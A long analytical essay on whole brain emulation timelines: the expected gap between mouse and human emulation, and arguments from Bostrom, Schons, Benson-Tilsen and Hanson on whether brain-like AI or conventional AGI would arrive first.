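The sequence gives the clearest warning if hardware is the last technology to arrive. Suppose that scanning and neuroscience are ready for both mice and humans, and that a laboratory can only just afford the computers to emulate one mouse. Schons counts 86 billion neurons in a human brain and 70 million in a mouse's, a ratio of about 1,200. If the computing requirement rises in proportion, the laboratory can't emulate a human on the same budget until computing is about 1,200 times cheaper. That takes about ten halvings of the price (2^10 = 1,024), so with one halving every two years, the first human emulation comes about 20 years after the mouse.

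A larger budget shortens the wait. If the human project can spend k times as much on computers as the mouse project did, then

wait in years = 2 × log₂(1,200 / k)

| Human budget compared with mouse budget | Halvings still needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 10.2 | 20 years |
| 10 times | 6.9 | 14 years |
| 100 times | 3.6 | 7 years |
| 1,000 times | 0.3 | Half a year |

Such an increase is likely, because investors would probably spend far more on a human emulation, which could do paid work, than on a mouse emulation, which is mainly useful for research. Schons expects the human project to cost tens of times as much as the mouse project. If spending on computers rose by the same proportion, the wait would be roughly 7 to 14 years, which is broadly consistent with his dates.

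Sandberg and Bostrom made a similar calculation in 2008, using synapses instead of neurons. On computing alone, they estimated how long before a human emulation each of these animals would become affordable at the same price:

| Animal | Share of human synapses | Lead if prices follow supercomputers | Lead if prices follow ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque monkey | 14% | 3.2 years | 5.4 years |
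| Cat | 3% | 5.6 years | 9.7 years |
| Rat | 0.26% | 9.6 years | 16 years |
| Mouse | 0.1% | 11 years | 19 years |

The gap between animal and human emulations is longer if computers improve more slowly. In these estimates, raising the budget from $1 million to $1 billion brings a human emulation forward by 11 or 19 years, depending on the trend in computing, which equals the mouse's lead over the human. A billion-dollar human project could therefore start in the same year as a million-dollar mouse project. The monkey's lead is short on either trend, so a cautious team that waited for a monkey emulation and then studied it for five years might find that it could already have afforded the human hardware.

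So far, though, hardware has not held back emulation of the smallest brains. Sandberg and Bostrom judged that computers in 2008 could already run fairly detailed models of a fruit fly's brain, but nobody has emulated a fly yet. Schons estimates that with the simplest neuron models, a mouse would need about 20 graphics processors and a human about 20,000, which a rich company could buy, although the human model would run slowly. The 20-year wait therefore depends on mammals needing much more detailed models than these, and on a fixed budget.

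### If neuroscience holds back every mammal

The gap between mouse and human emulation could close almost completely if neuroscience is the last requirement to be met. Mice and humans are both mammals, and modellers may be missing a rule that both brains depend on, such as how cortical synapses change over weeks. Once they found it, they could use it to emulate both species.

The earlier scenario shows the effect. Laboratories could scan a human brain from 2037, but a project with $10 million for computing could not afford the hardware to emulate one until 2048. The same budget would buy the hardware for a mouse emulation in about 2028. Suppose that mouse scans are ready in 2030 and that the same neuroscience discoveries serve both animals.

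| Neuroscience ready | First mouse | First human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2030 | 2048 | 18 years |
| 2040 | 2040 | 2048 | 8 years |
| 2055 | 2055 | 2055 | None |

Between 2030 and 2048, each year of delay in neuroscience shortens the warning by a year. After 2048, the only warning is the time people spend on tests. One commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* thought that anybody who can emulate a brain with a small neocortex, such as a mouse's, already has the technology for a human brain, which is "just an quantitative extension". On that view, the last table is the most worrying one.

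Late investment would make the jump to human emulation more sudden. If investors arrive only after scientists have solved the fundamental problems, Sandberg and Bostrom expect the money to go into scaling up existing demonstrations. A project could then move from a mouse to a human as fast as it could build microscopes.

Small animals might reduce this danger. If the missing rule applies to all nervous systems, it will hold back fly emulation too, and researchers would probably find it sooner in flies, where experiments are cheap, than in mammals. But if the rule applies only to mammals, a successful fly emulation could mislead forecasters. They would expect a mouse within a decade, see nothing for 30 years, and then get the mouse and the human almost together. The mouse would probably still come first, because a careful team would test its model on mice before using it on a person. But the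 lead might be only months, and a team racing others would be tempted to shorten it.

### If nobody can record a human brain cell by cell

Human brains are much harder to record than those of small animals. The most complete recording method makes neurons produce a fluorescent protein that lights up when they are active. This requires genetic engineering, and the microscope can image only a small region at a time. Doctors record from single neurons in some patients, but only in tiny areas and for medical reasons. So modellers can't fit a model to the activity of a whole human brain.

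Mice have nearly the same problem. Optical methods can record about a million mouse neurons at roughly 20 readings per second each, or 20 million readings per second in total. Schons assumes that a complete recording needs 200 readings per neuron per second, which comes to 14 billion per second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. Current methods therefore fall short by a factor of 700 for the mouse and 860,000 for the human. He expects recording every cell in a brain to stay out of reach, for now, in any animal with a brain larger than a cubic millimetre, and a mouse's brain is more than 400 times that size.

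On this account, the hardest step is from the fly to the mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to prepare for it in small animals. Researchers would record an animal's brain activity, disturb chosen neurons to see what changes, and then map the wiring and molecules of the same animal. Modellers would use the data to learn how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure, and would then apply this to larger brains. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google has recorded 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and then scanned the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. The work has cost more than $10 million since 2019, according to Schons, who thinks further datasets should be much cheaper.

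A mouse emulation built in this way would answer most of the objection, because its builders would also have had to do without complete recordings. Humans would still be harder to emulate in one respect. Researchers can correct a mouse model by recording a different region in each of hundreds of animals and by switching neurons on and off, but they can't do this to people. If human neurons differ from mouse neurons in some way that scans don't show, the first human emulation will get that difference wrong, and its builders may not know where to look for the error. Work on monkeys could catch some of these errors, which is a good reason to include that step even if a team has the hardware to skip it.

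### How to test an emulation that cannot speak

A human emulation could describe its childhood, and the original's friends could say whether it was right. An emulated mouse can't report anything, so experimenters would have to judge it by its behaviour and neural activity. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training an animal before the scan and checking whether the emulation still gives the trained response. They also suggest that people who know a particular animal should be able to recognise its emulation, a test that would work better for a monkey than for a snail.

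Training could provide quite strong evidence that scans capture what individual animals have learned. Suppose experimenters train each of ten mice to prefer a different smell, then scan and emulate them all. A model of a typical mouse would pick the right smell by luck about one time in ten, so the chance of all ten emulations picking correctly by luck would be about one in ten billion. The generic mouse that Schons expects would fail this test because it would mix data from many animals. It could still be a great scientific achievement, but it would offer little reassurance to a person considering a scan in order to survive.

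Other tests would check whether the model works for the right reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues want emulations to match recorded activity, behave correctly in a body, and respond as the animal would when experimenters disturb particular neurons. The field has no agreed standard for judging any of this, so two laboratories could disagree about whether the same mouse emulation had succeeded. The milestone that Bostrom hoped would settle the forecast might therefore be disputed.

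An animal's inability to speak is only a limited handicap, because speech can mislead too. The language model trained on a diary could also claim to be the diary's author. Experimenters would learn more from a memory they could check than from the emulation's assurance that it felt like itself. But experiments on animals can't test everything a human emulation must preserve. A monkey has no language, profession or life story to tell, so the first human emulation would be the first test of whether emulation preserves these things, however many animals had been emulated before.

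Testing on animals also raises the question of whether the emulations can suffer. Sandberg has argued that experimenters should assume that an emulated animal may have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly, because being cruel to something that can feel is worse than being needlessly kind to software. He worries that early, flawed versions might be in distress without anybody noticing. Experimenters could relieve pain better than drugs do by switching off the output of the pain system, which would have no side effects, but only if they knew which parts of the brain produce suffering. The 2008 roadmap adds that emulated mammals might need a convincing virtual world to stay well in the long term. Such precautions would make mammals more expensive to emulate, and laws on animal experiments might eventually cover software. Some laboratories would then stay with insects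 for longer. Others might cut short the work on monkeys and turn to human volunteers, who can consent.

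## The view that brain research will produce brain-like AI before human emulations

A laboratory that progresses from emulating flies to emulating mice will learn a good deal about how brains work, and AI developers can use its published findings. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, expects this work to lead to brain-like (neuromorphic) AI before a human emulation. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a 2014 article for The Conversation, he writes that before engineers can copy a brain well enough to preserve its owner's beliefs, desires and personality, they will probably be able to make a cruder copy with a distorted, roughly human mind. Even before that, he writes, their efforts "would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI".

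A faithful emulation has to get nearly everything about a brain right, and even a distorted one, which can contain many errors, has to work as a mind. The builders of neuromorphic AI need only the principles that make brains good at learning and thinking, and they can use ordinary engineering for the rest. Suppose neuroscientists discover how the cortex learns ten years before anybody can read synapse strengths from a scan. An emulation project would have to wait the ten years because a person's memories depend on those strengths, but an AI developer could start with random strengths and train the machine.

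Some spillover of this kind seems likely. But a better learning rule for robots would count as spillover too, and it could be a long way from AGI. AGI built on brain principles comes before human emulation only if

t_principles + d < t_human

where t_principles is the year in which neuroscientists know enough of the brain's principles, d is the number of years AI developers need to turn them into AGI, and t_human is the year of the first human emulation. Bostrom's argument is a good reason to think that t_principles comes before t_human. It gives much less guidance about d.

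### Why Bostrom considers it the least safe

Bostrom cares about this argument mainly because of safety. He thinks the result would probably be bad if people tried to build emulations and got neuromorphic AI instead. *Superintelligence 27* (2015), another set of notes from the reading group on his book, lists three supposed advantages of emulation over AI and his doubts about each.

The first supposed advantage of emulations is that people know how humans perform, so an emulation should hold fewer surprises. But nobody knows how a modified emulation would behave, and a carefully designed AI could also be easy to understand. The second is that an emulation would inherit human values. Bostrom replies that humans are often not very nice, and that a copy might be accurate enough to do paid work but not accurate enough to keep the original's values. The third is a slower transition, which would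 give people more time to react. Bostrom finds it unclear why the transition would be slower, and thinks a slow one would make competition among many powers more likely.

Neuromorphic AI could lack the advantages of both carefully designed AI and human emulations. Its builders would use mechanisms they only partly understood, so they would lose the clarity of a careful design. They also wouldn't be copying a person, so they couldn't count on getting a person's values. A machine might learn as the human cortex does but have nothing like the parts of the brain that make most people care about each other. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eth, who helped make the 2013 forecast, reports that Bostrom ranks neuromorphic AGI as the least safe of the three kinds. On this ranking, it would be messier than AGI built from the ground up, and therefore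 harder to align, which means giving it the goals its builders intend.

The comparison with conventional AI looks weaker now than it did in 2014. Developers can inspect every number inside a large language model and still can't explain most of what it does, so neuromorphic AI might not be any messier. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, questions the other end of the ranking, arguing that emulations aren't obviously more trustworthy than AI.

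Even if emulation came first, somebody might build a more powerful AI later. Bostrom thinks this second transition would probably be less explosive, because emulations would already be numerous and fast. They might also be better than humans at controlling the later AI. This benefit depends on emulations lasting long enough to prepare. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, an online discussion, offers the hypothesis that something more effective would replace human emulations almost as soon as they existed, too soon for them to prepare.

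### The 2011 workshop's advice

After its 2011 Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, held a two-day strategy workshop. One question was whether people who want AI to turn out well should try to speed up emulation. The main attraction was that if a careful group had fast emulations before anybody else, its researchers could spend thousands of subjective years making AI safe. Without emulation, they would have perhaps 50 to 150 years before somebody built AGI or another disaster intervened.

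The organisers used expert elicitation, in which participants express their judgments as probabilities. The workshop's report put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if conventional AI came first. It also considered neuromorphic AI likely to arrive before emulation. The arguments didn't settle which order would be safest, so the group used timing as a tiebreaker. Work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner and leave less time to prepare, so the group's best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation. According to the report, the elicitation had many shortcomings, so the probabilities show little more than what the participants believed.

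A made-up example shows how much the advice depends on spillover. Suppose that a large effort in brain emulation would overtake conventional AI, and that the chance of a good outcome is 30% if emulation comes first and 5% if neuromorphic AI does. Let p be the probability that the effort produces emulation first. It improves on the workshop's 14% if

30p + 5(1 − p) > 14

which requires p to be above 36%. If neuromorphic AI has a 10% chance of turning out well, p needs to be only 20%. So somebody who thinks that neuromorphic AI is about as safe as conventional AI should worry much less about spillover than Bostrom does.

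The tiebreaker also applies beyond emulation. If it is bad for superintelligence to arrive sooner, then nobody should speed up conventional AI either. When a reader of the report raised this, the institute replied that it agreed and had already recommended the same in print.

### Useful pieces before a whole person

The most detailed recent version of the spillover argument is *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026), an essay that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen published on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. He thinks that AGI would probably wipe out humanity and that a faithful human emulation might be able to prevent this, but he opposes the research because he thinks it would produce brain-like AI first. He says he is far from an expert in neuroscience. He also has a rival plan, making people more intelligent, which he presents on his project page *Human intelligence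 amplification @ Berkeley Genomics Project*.

The essay's central concept is the partial brain emulation, a working model of some part or aspect of a brain that contributes to the brain's intelligence. The model doesn't have to speak or think, so one that accurately predicts a single neuron's behaviour over a long period would count. Benson-Tilsen also uses the term for the methods and knowledge needed to make such models.

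The first is that scientists come to understand the brain piece by piece. Some regions are easier to reach than others, some cell types are rarer, and some processes take milliseconds while others take days. Some structures repeat across the whole cortex, so a model of one might work for many, while others are unique. Scanning methods have to trade resolution against speed, coverage and cost. Because the difficulties vary so much, scientists will solve some problems long before others. Benson-Tilsen admits that a team could in principle spend 95% of its effort building a scanner, with no brain data, and then get all the data at once, but he considers this very unlikely.

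The second step is that some of the early pieces will be useful. A human mind is powerful because many mechanisms work together, and a project can't finish an emulation without reproducing them. He therefore expects it to have powerful pieces some time before it has a whole person. By his reckoning, solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problems would do harm, and only solving nearly all of them would do good. (These percentages are a way of putting the point and don't come from measurements.)

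In the third step, AI developers use the pieces. They are better than neuroscientists at finding uses for a new mechanism, and they already have the computers and training methods to test it. Some companies, such as Flourish, are already trying to find the brain's core algorithm. A secret project might keep its results to itself, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that such a large project could stay secret for the many years it would need. People change jobs, and outsiders learn something just from hearing that a method works.

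One reader of the essay replied that none of this matters, because AI companies have no trouble making their systems more capable. Benson-Tilsen answered that supporters of emulation can't easily say this. They want emulations because they believe a human mind can do something important that AI can't yet do. If so, the project will at some point put that ability into a computer, probably before it has copied a whole person. This argument is stronger against people who want emulation as a defence against AI than against those who want it for medicine or their own survival.

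Benson-Tilsen thinks, however, that ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations soon, because they are hard to make and most neuroscientists aren't trying to make them. He thinks the danger comes mainly from projects that aim to emulate whole brains. If nobody seriously funds those projects, they will produce neither neuromorphic AGI nor human emulations.

His first two steps are convincing about the order of events, because a project that can copy a whole brain could almost certainly have copied part of one earlier. They don't show how long the gap would be. If a useful part is copied 15 years before the first human emulation, AI developers have plenty of time to build brain-like AI from it, but with only six months they may not finish.

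### Filling gaps with machine learning

Emulation projects may not wait for neuroscientists to work out every mechanism. If a scan is missing values, they can train the model until it performs well, as AI developers train a neural network. Benson-Tilsen thinks this would make the spillover worse, because training adds ability faster than it adds human likeness.

Suppose a team has copied the fast electrical activity of a human cortex but doesn't know how its neurons change over hours and days. It adds an artificial learning rule and adjusts it until the model learns as well as a person. Many rules could pass that test, but human brains use only one of them, or a small family. The team can easily measure whether the model learns a task, but not whether it learns the way humans do. The model might behave like the original person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge as the artificial rule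 changes it, which would make it a simulation rather than an emulation in the roadmap's terms.

The team would also have shown AI developers how to train an incomplete piece of a brain into something more capable. The developers could then repeat the procedure without caring whether the result stayed human.

How well this criticism applies depends on what the training is for. Training a model to match recorded neurons, as Zanichelli and colleagues propose for small animals, tends to make it more like the brain, while training it to perform a task tends to make it more useful. Benson-Tilsen points to two fruit fly models from 2024 with parameters fitted to behaviour or task performance, but he says he may be reading too much into the 2025 report's remarks on machine learning.

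His worry is strongest for slow changes, such as those involving gene activity or the growth of new connections. The 2025 report's main example of inferring function from structure is a study that predicted the strength of synapses from their size. Even if that method worked for every electrical property, it wouldn't reveal how a neuron changes over a day. The recordings needed to model those changes would be hard to get, so a team in a hurry would be tempted to use whatever learning rule worked best. Learning is also the ability that AI developers would most like to copy from brains.

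### An emulated mouse as a laboratory

A working mouse emulation would give researchers a much better way to study intelligence than a living mouse does. They could record from every neuron, run experiments on identical copies of the same brain, and return the emulation to its state before an experiment, none of which they can do with a living mouse.

Researchers could start a thousand copies of a mouse emulation from exactly the same state and change one thing in each. If one copy failed to learn a maze, they would know that its one change was responsible. They could also run the copies at a thousand times normal speed, so that two weeks of training would take 20 minutes and a mouse's two-year life less than 18 hours. They could remove a receptor, stop one form of plasticity, or replace detailed neurons with simple ones, and see whether the animal still learned. Emulation researchers would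 want to do these experiments anyway, because every detail they can safely leave out makes a human emulation cheaper. But AI developers would learn from the same experiments which of the brain's mechanisms they need.

Supporters of emulation see this as a benefit. Schons describes emulations as a tool for discovering nature's computational solutions "so that we might deploy them elsewhere". Benson-Tilsen also expects emulations to lead to such uses, but fears them.

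Benson-Tilsen also expects people to scale up an emulated mouse brain. The reader who thought that AI companies needed no help from brain research also argued that researchers should start with flies and mice because these are safe, and that an emulated mouse would never become a superintelligence however long it ran. Benson-Tilsen agreed that the mouse alone wasn't his concern. But while the original team worked towards a human emulation, somebody else could take the mouse emulation, or rebuild it with similar methods, multiply its cortex many times over, and train the result as an AI. He thought this would be even more plausible with a small primate or a chimpanzee.

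The reader thought a superintelligence grown from a chimpanzee would probably be better aligned than one grown from a language model. Benson-Tilsen replied that other people could use the chimpanzee emulation as part of a system they trained however they liked, so the chimpanzee's natural dispositions might not survive.

Nobody knows whether enlarging a mouse's cortex would make it much more intelligent. A commenter on *Superintelligence 27* points out that elephants have more neurons than humans, but mostly in the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement. He roughly estimates that an elephant's cortex has a third as many neurons as ours. So it matters where the extra neurons are, and presumably how they connect. He also argues that elephants are about as intelligent as their cortex would predict, and that much of the remaining gap between them and adult humans comes from our culture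 and education. If he is right, an enlarged mouse cortex could gain a great deal from training on human writing, provided it could learn language at all.

Enlarging a mouse emulation to the size of a human brain would also multiply its neurons by about 1,200, so it would need about as much computing as a human emulation. If hardware is the last obstacle to emulating a human, it will also stop anybody from running the enlarged mouse at the same level of detail. Neuromorphic AI could then overtake human emulation only if its builders learned which details they could leave out. By the roadmap's estimates, a coarser model could cut the computing by a factor of up to ten million. A human emulation might use some of the same savings, but it would have to keep a particular person's memories and character, while AI developers could drop anything that didn't help the machine do its work.

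### Why cheap hardware would speed things up

The amount of hardware determines how much work this laboratory can do. The project in the earlier scenario always has $10 million worth of up-to-date computers, enough to run one mouse in 2028 and one human in 2048, with prices halving every two years. Between 2030 and 2048 it could run about 3,000 mouse-years of experiments, where a mouse-year is one emulated mouse running for a year at normal speed. That is about 78,000 two-week experiments. The table shows how long the same amount of work would take if the missing neuroscience arrived later.

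| Neuroscience ready | Mice the project can run at first | Time needed for 3,000 mouse-years | First human emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2 | 18 years | 2048 |
| 2040 | 64 | 8 years | 2048 |
| 2055 | About 11,600 | 3 months | 2055 |
| 2065 | About 371,000 | 3 days | 2065 |

In the first two rows, AI developers have a long time to learn from the mouse before a human emulation arrives, although about half of the experiments take place in the last two years. In the last two rows they have almost no time, but the experiments take hardly any. Cheap hardware speeds up both neuromorphic AI and human emulation, so it doesn't clearly favour neuromorphic AI, but it does make a sudden result more likely whichever comes first.

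Experiments are only part of d. People also have to devise and interpret them and design an AI that uses the results, and running the emulated mice a thousand times faster doesn't speed up that work by the same factor. AI systems that do research might take over some of it. Without them, even the project of 2065 would probably need years to get from its first emulated mouse to AGI, and its human emulation could be ready sooner.

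Plentiful hardware would help AI developers in two other ways. First, hardware can partly replace understanding, so a developer with enough computing power can try thousands of variations on a cortical circuit and keep the best without knowing why it works. Bostrom thinks brute-force methods like this would probably make the outcome more dangerous. Second, once a brain-like AGI worked, its owner would have a hardware overshoot like the one Sandberg describes for emulations.

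### Whether neurons are like transistors

One reader of the 2011 workshop's report didn't see why neuromorphic AI should come first. Scientists would have good models of neurons before they had a model of a whole brain, but a neuron is only a component. Engineers understood transistors very well for decades without knowing how to build AGI from them. If the same were true of neurons, going from a model of a neuron to brain-like AI would be about as hard as going from a transistor to conventional AI.

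Another reader answered that evolution has adapted neurons for making intelligence, while nobody designed transistors for that. Brains also provide a finished example of how to put neurons together, which designers can copy or learn from. Some of the brain's subsystems are simpler than others, so people will probably be able to simulate those before the whole brain.

This answer is better for some stages of research than others. A designer with a model of a neuron but no connectome knows little about how neurons are arranged, so the comparison with transistors is quite fair at that stage. Once laboratories can map a mammal's cortex, the designer has the arrangement too. Even then, some features of neurons have nothing to do with intelligence, and the designer would have to work out which ones are there because neurons must feed themselves, repair themselves and grow from a single fertilised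 cell.

The reader of Benson-Tilsen's essay who wanted to start with flies and mice also used language models to argue that a complete record of a system doesn't explain it. Researchers can see every activation inside these models but haven't derived a theory of intelligence from them, and a perfect recording of a cortex might not yield one either. The example also supports Benson-Tilsen, because developers kept making language models more capable without such a theory. If developers could do the same with simulated brain tissue, they could use the recording and the connectome long before anyone understood them.

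Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also commented on the essay, gives another reason why understanding a small part of the brain could be enough to build brain-like AI. He believes that the whole cortex runs roughly the same learning algorithm. If so, developers could study how any patch of it learns and wouldn't need to understand thousands of separate regions, so t_principles could be much earlier than t_human. If each region instead uses its own methods, understanding any one of them would be less useful for AI, and developers might need to understand most of them.

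### Copying without understanding

If a brain can be copied without being understood, as the roadmap assumes, a project might avoid the spillover by adopting a policy of not looking for algorithms, sharing nothing until the whole emulation worked, and destroying its results if it failed.

Benson-Tilsen grants that this makes sense in theory. With a scanner that recorded every atom in a brain and a computer that could simulate them all, a team could go straight from brain tissue to an emulated person. He doesn't think this would work in practice, though he says he gives little argument for that view. He observes that people who claim emulation is easier than it looks usually propose a shortcut, such as reusing one good neuron model everywhere or ignoring molecules that don't matter. Every shortcut requires the team to understand something about the brain or build a partial model of it, and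 other people could use either.

Byrnes considers copying without any understanding impractical too. Even the fastest modern computer, he says, couldn't run the 1972 video game Pong in real time by simulating the individual transistors in its chips. A programmer has to know the transistors' logic. But someone who knows how groups of transistors form logic gates, and how the gates connect, can copy the game without knowing how it keeps score. Sandberg and Bostrom want a similar intermediate level for brains, at which the builder understands neurons and synapses but not thought.

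A team might copy the brain's fast electrical signals but leave out the slower molecular changes involved in learning, so that AI developers couldn't take the learning algorithm. Benson-Tilsen replies that such a copy might be accurate for a second or for 30 seconds, but not for ten minutes, and that it couldn't form new long-term memories or develop new ideas. He guesses that an emulation accurate for one minute would be about as useful as a modern language model, which people already have. But he acknowledges that he could be wrong, because this kind of emulation might turn out to be both easy and useful.

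His most general reply is that a team that can copy a whole brain without understanding it can also copy a small piece of cortex in the same way, and could probably have done so earlier. The team's scanner and software would then be enough to give AI developers working copies of such pieces, even if the team never published a theory.

The more an emulation project can achieve without understanding the brain, the less theory it gives to AI and the weaker Bostrom's argument becomes. Even without any theory, though, developers could connect a copied patch of cortex to a camera, make thousands of copies and train the connections between them. But they couldn't simplify a patch they didn't understand, so they would have to simulate all of its detail. They could afford this if hardware had been plentiful for years. But if hardware were the last requirement for emulation to be met, a machine with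 enough patches to match a human cortex could cost about as much to run as a human emulation.

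## The view that conventional AI arrives first and emulation follows it

The 2026 memo that doubts whether emulations would be more trustworthy than AI argues at length that AI developers may not need anything from brain research. Its author expects AGI within 20 years, probably within 5 to 10, and thinks a human emulation is unlikely before the mid-2040s unless AGI comes first and helps to build it. The same lead would put conventional AI ahead of neuromorphic AI, which has yet to produce anything that competes with language models.

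The author wrote the memo with help from the language model Claude, which produced most of the appendices, so the sources of the memo's figures are worth checking. The summary attributes the mid-2040s date to "expert timelines", but the supporting forecast the author quotes is Schons's optimistic one, for the late 2040s. That later date supports the memo's order slightly better than the summary's date does, although it is one person's guess and not a consensus.

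The author also thinks Schons has in mind a brain whose synapses never change. That seems to be a misreading, since Schons lists plasticity among the things an emulation must include. The confusion may come from the 2025 report Schons led, whose computing estimates leave out long-term plasticity. The author cites no outside source for the AGI date. He or she says everyone who has thought about the matter seems to expect AGI well before emulation, but Hanson, who has thought about it for decades, did not.

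### How far conventional AI has come

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4, released in 2023, at three and a half minutes. By May 2026 METR had put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported in 2026 that AI agents had improved at coding faster than its members expected. One member had thought that before AI could take over coding, a model would need to complete tasks about three years long with 80% reliability. After trying Claude Opus 4.6, he reduced the required length to one year.

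Mathematicians have noticed a similar change. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem but still unloads his own dishwasher. The difference matters for emulation because much of the work of scanning a brain is physical, like unloading a dishwasher.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) claims that the company has built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It made the measurements itself, and people still choose the research priorities. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed somebody to intervene. Such a system could affect the order of arrival without being an AGI, by helping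 its developers to build one.

### How the dates compare

Forecasts of AGI change quickly. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, host Rob Wiblin recalls recording a video about why many experts expected AGI later than they had a year before. By the time he published it, opinion was moving the other way. Within two months, the programmer Andrej Karpathy went from calling AI agents "slop" to calling them "alien tools".

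*My AI Opinions*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, uses a much more demanding definition: AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. In its June 2026 results, the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date, if that happens, is 2050. This implies a chance of roughly 40% by 2050 (half of 80%), although the two medians come from separate questions and can't be combined exactly.

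| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| The memo's author | AGI | Probably 2031–2036, and by 2046 |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AI better than top professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Schons | First human emulation | Late 2040s, possibly 20–50 years later |

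Emulation could still come first on the table's figures. Alexander gives a 25% chance that AGI won't exist by 2045, and the institute's figures imply about a 60% chance that it won't by 2050. Suppose emulation has a one-in-three chance of overtaking AGI in those cases, which is generous given Schons's error bars. Emulation would then have about an 8% chance of coming first on Alexander's figures and 20% on the institute's.

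Even the 20% is probably too high. The institute has concluded from recent benchmarks that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. An AI that fell slightly short of the institute's definition could also do most of what people mean by AGI. Slow progress in AI would probably delay emulation too, because Schons's dates depend on better software for proofreading and modelling.

Conventional AI could still stall. Alexander's reasons for later dates include a shortage of computing power around 2028 and the possibility that AI will need a better way to learn and remember while it works than notes in a scratchpad. Brains do learn while they work, so the second problem would help neuromorphic AI more than emulation. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that superintelligence will come from "brain-like AGI" and not from larger language models. If he is right, developers might need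 the cortex's learning algorithm, but they still wouldn't need a copy of anybody's brain.

### Hanson's case for emulation first

Hanson long argued that emulation would arrive well before conventional AGI. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, he compared a brain to an old program to be run on a new computer. Rewriting the program means guessing how it works, whereas an emulator can run it unchanged. Hanson thought the technologies needed to emulate brains would probably be good enough within about a century.

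He expected conventional AI, meaning algorithms that people write by hand, including statistical ones, to take much longer. He estimated that at past rates of progress it would need two to four centuries to match humans in a typical subfield of AI.

Some readers objected that if emulations did come first, they would build a conventional AGI within hours. Hanson replied that if AGI is 300 years away at today's rate of growth, with the economy doubling every 15 years, it is 20 doublings away. If emulations arrive halfway there, ten doublings remain, and an emulation economy that doubles every month would complete them in ten months. That is less than a year for humans, but Hanson considered it a whole era because fast emulations could live through ten or more subjective centuries in that time.

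Machine learning has undermined Hanson's comparison. Developers now train networks on human text instead of writing the rules by hand, so they can reproduce human abilities without understanding them, just as the builders of an emulation could. They can also collect their data from the internet instead of slicing a brain to get it.

Hanson did not change his mind when language models first became famous. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 was still among the newest examples, he put his median date for AGI at about 2150. He was "pretty sure" it wouldn't arrive within 30 years and offered to bet on it. He guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first. He pointed out that impressive demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950, including the ones that drew him into nine years of AI research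 in the 1980s. He also noted that AI earned far less than other computer systems and that its share was rising very slowly. In another essay, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes and disputes, he expected the economy to start growing much faster "sometime in the next few centuries".

By Hanson's own test, the evidence has moved against him. AI companies still earn very little compared with human workers, but Alexander notes that their revenue has grown faster than personal-computer companies' revenue did at the same stage. In a more recent essay, *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson writes that recent events haven't taught us much more about AI's effects on society. He discusses AIs and emulations together, as populations that could grow fast enough to push wages below what humans can live on. The essay is about AI's effects on society, so it is weak evidence about whether he still expects emulation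 to come first.

### What AGI would speed up

If AGI comes first, it could help to build an emulation. It would save the most labor by tracing neurons and correcting the traces. Schons says a person can need 40 hours or more to proofread one mouse neuron. At that rate, the 70 million neurons in a mouse's brain would take 2.8 billion hours, or a year's work for about 1.4 million people. An AGI could also design experiments, write better simulation software and look for patterns in the results.

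It couldn't make chemicals soak into tissue much faster. More microscopes would shorten the imaging, but the memo's author thinks the chemical steps alone would take several weeks however much equipment a project had.

The speed of biological processes also limits research on plasticity. To learn how neurons change, a laboratory can grow them from stem cells, wait one to three months for them to mature, stimulate them, and then destroy them to read out their molecules. An AGI could choose more informative experiments and so need fewer of them, but each batch of neurons would take as long to mature as before. An experiment on a change that happens over weeks would also still have to last for weeks.

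Computer simulations of the molecules in a synapse might replace some of these experiments. An appendix to the memo, written mostly by Claude, roughly calculates that each simulated measurement currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. The appendix's more useful point is that AI can improve a simulation's algorithms, possibly by a great deal, but can't make a neuron grow faster. The more an AGI can simulate accurately, the sooner emulation could follow, though it would still need some real neurons to check the simulations.

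### A timetable for emulation after AGI

The memo divides the remaining work into three steps. They have to happen largely in order, because a mouse emulation is a poor test until the model includes roughly correct plasticity rules, and nobody should destroy a human brain before the method has worked on mice.

| Step | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rules by which neurons respond and change | Grow and test two to four batches of neurons | 3–12 months |
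| Test on mice | Scan at least one mouse, emulate it and compare its behaviour | 2–4 months |
| Scan a human | Prepare and image the tissue, then reconstruct the brain | 2–4 months |

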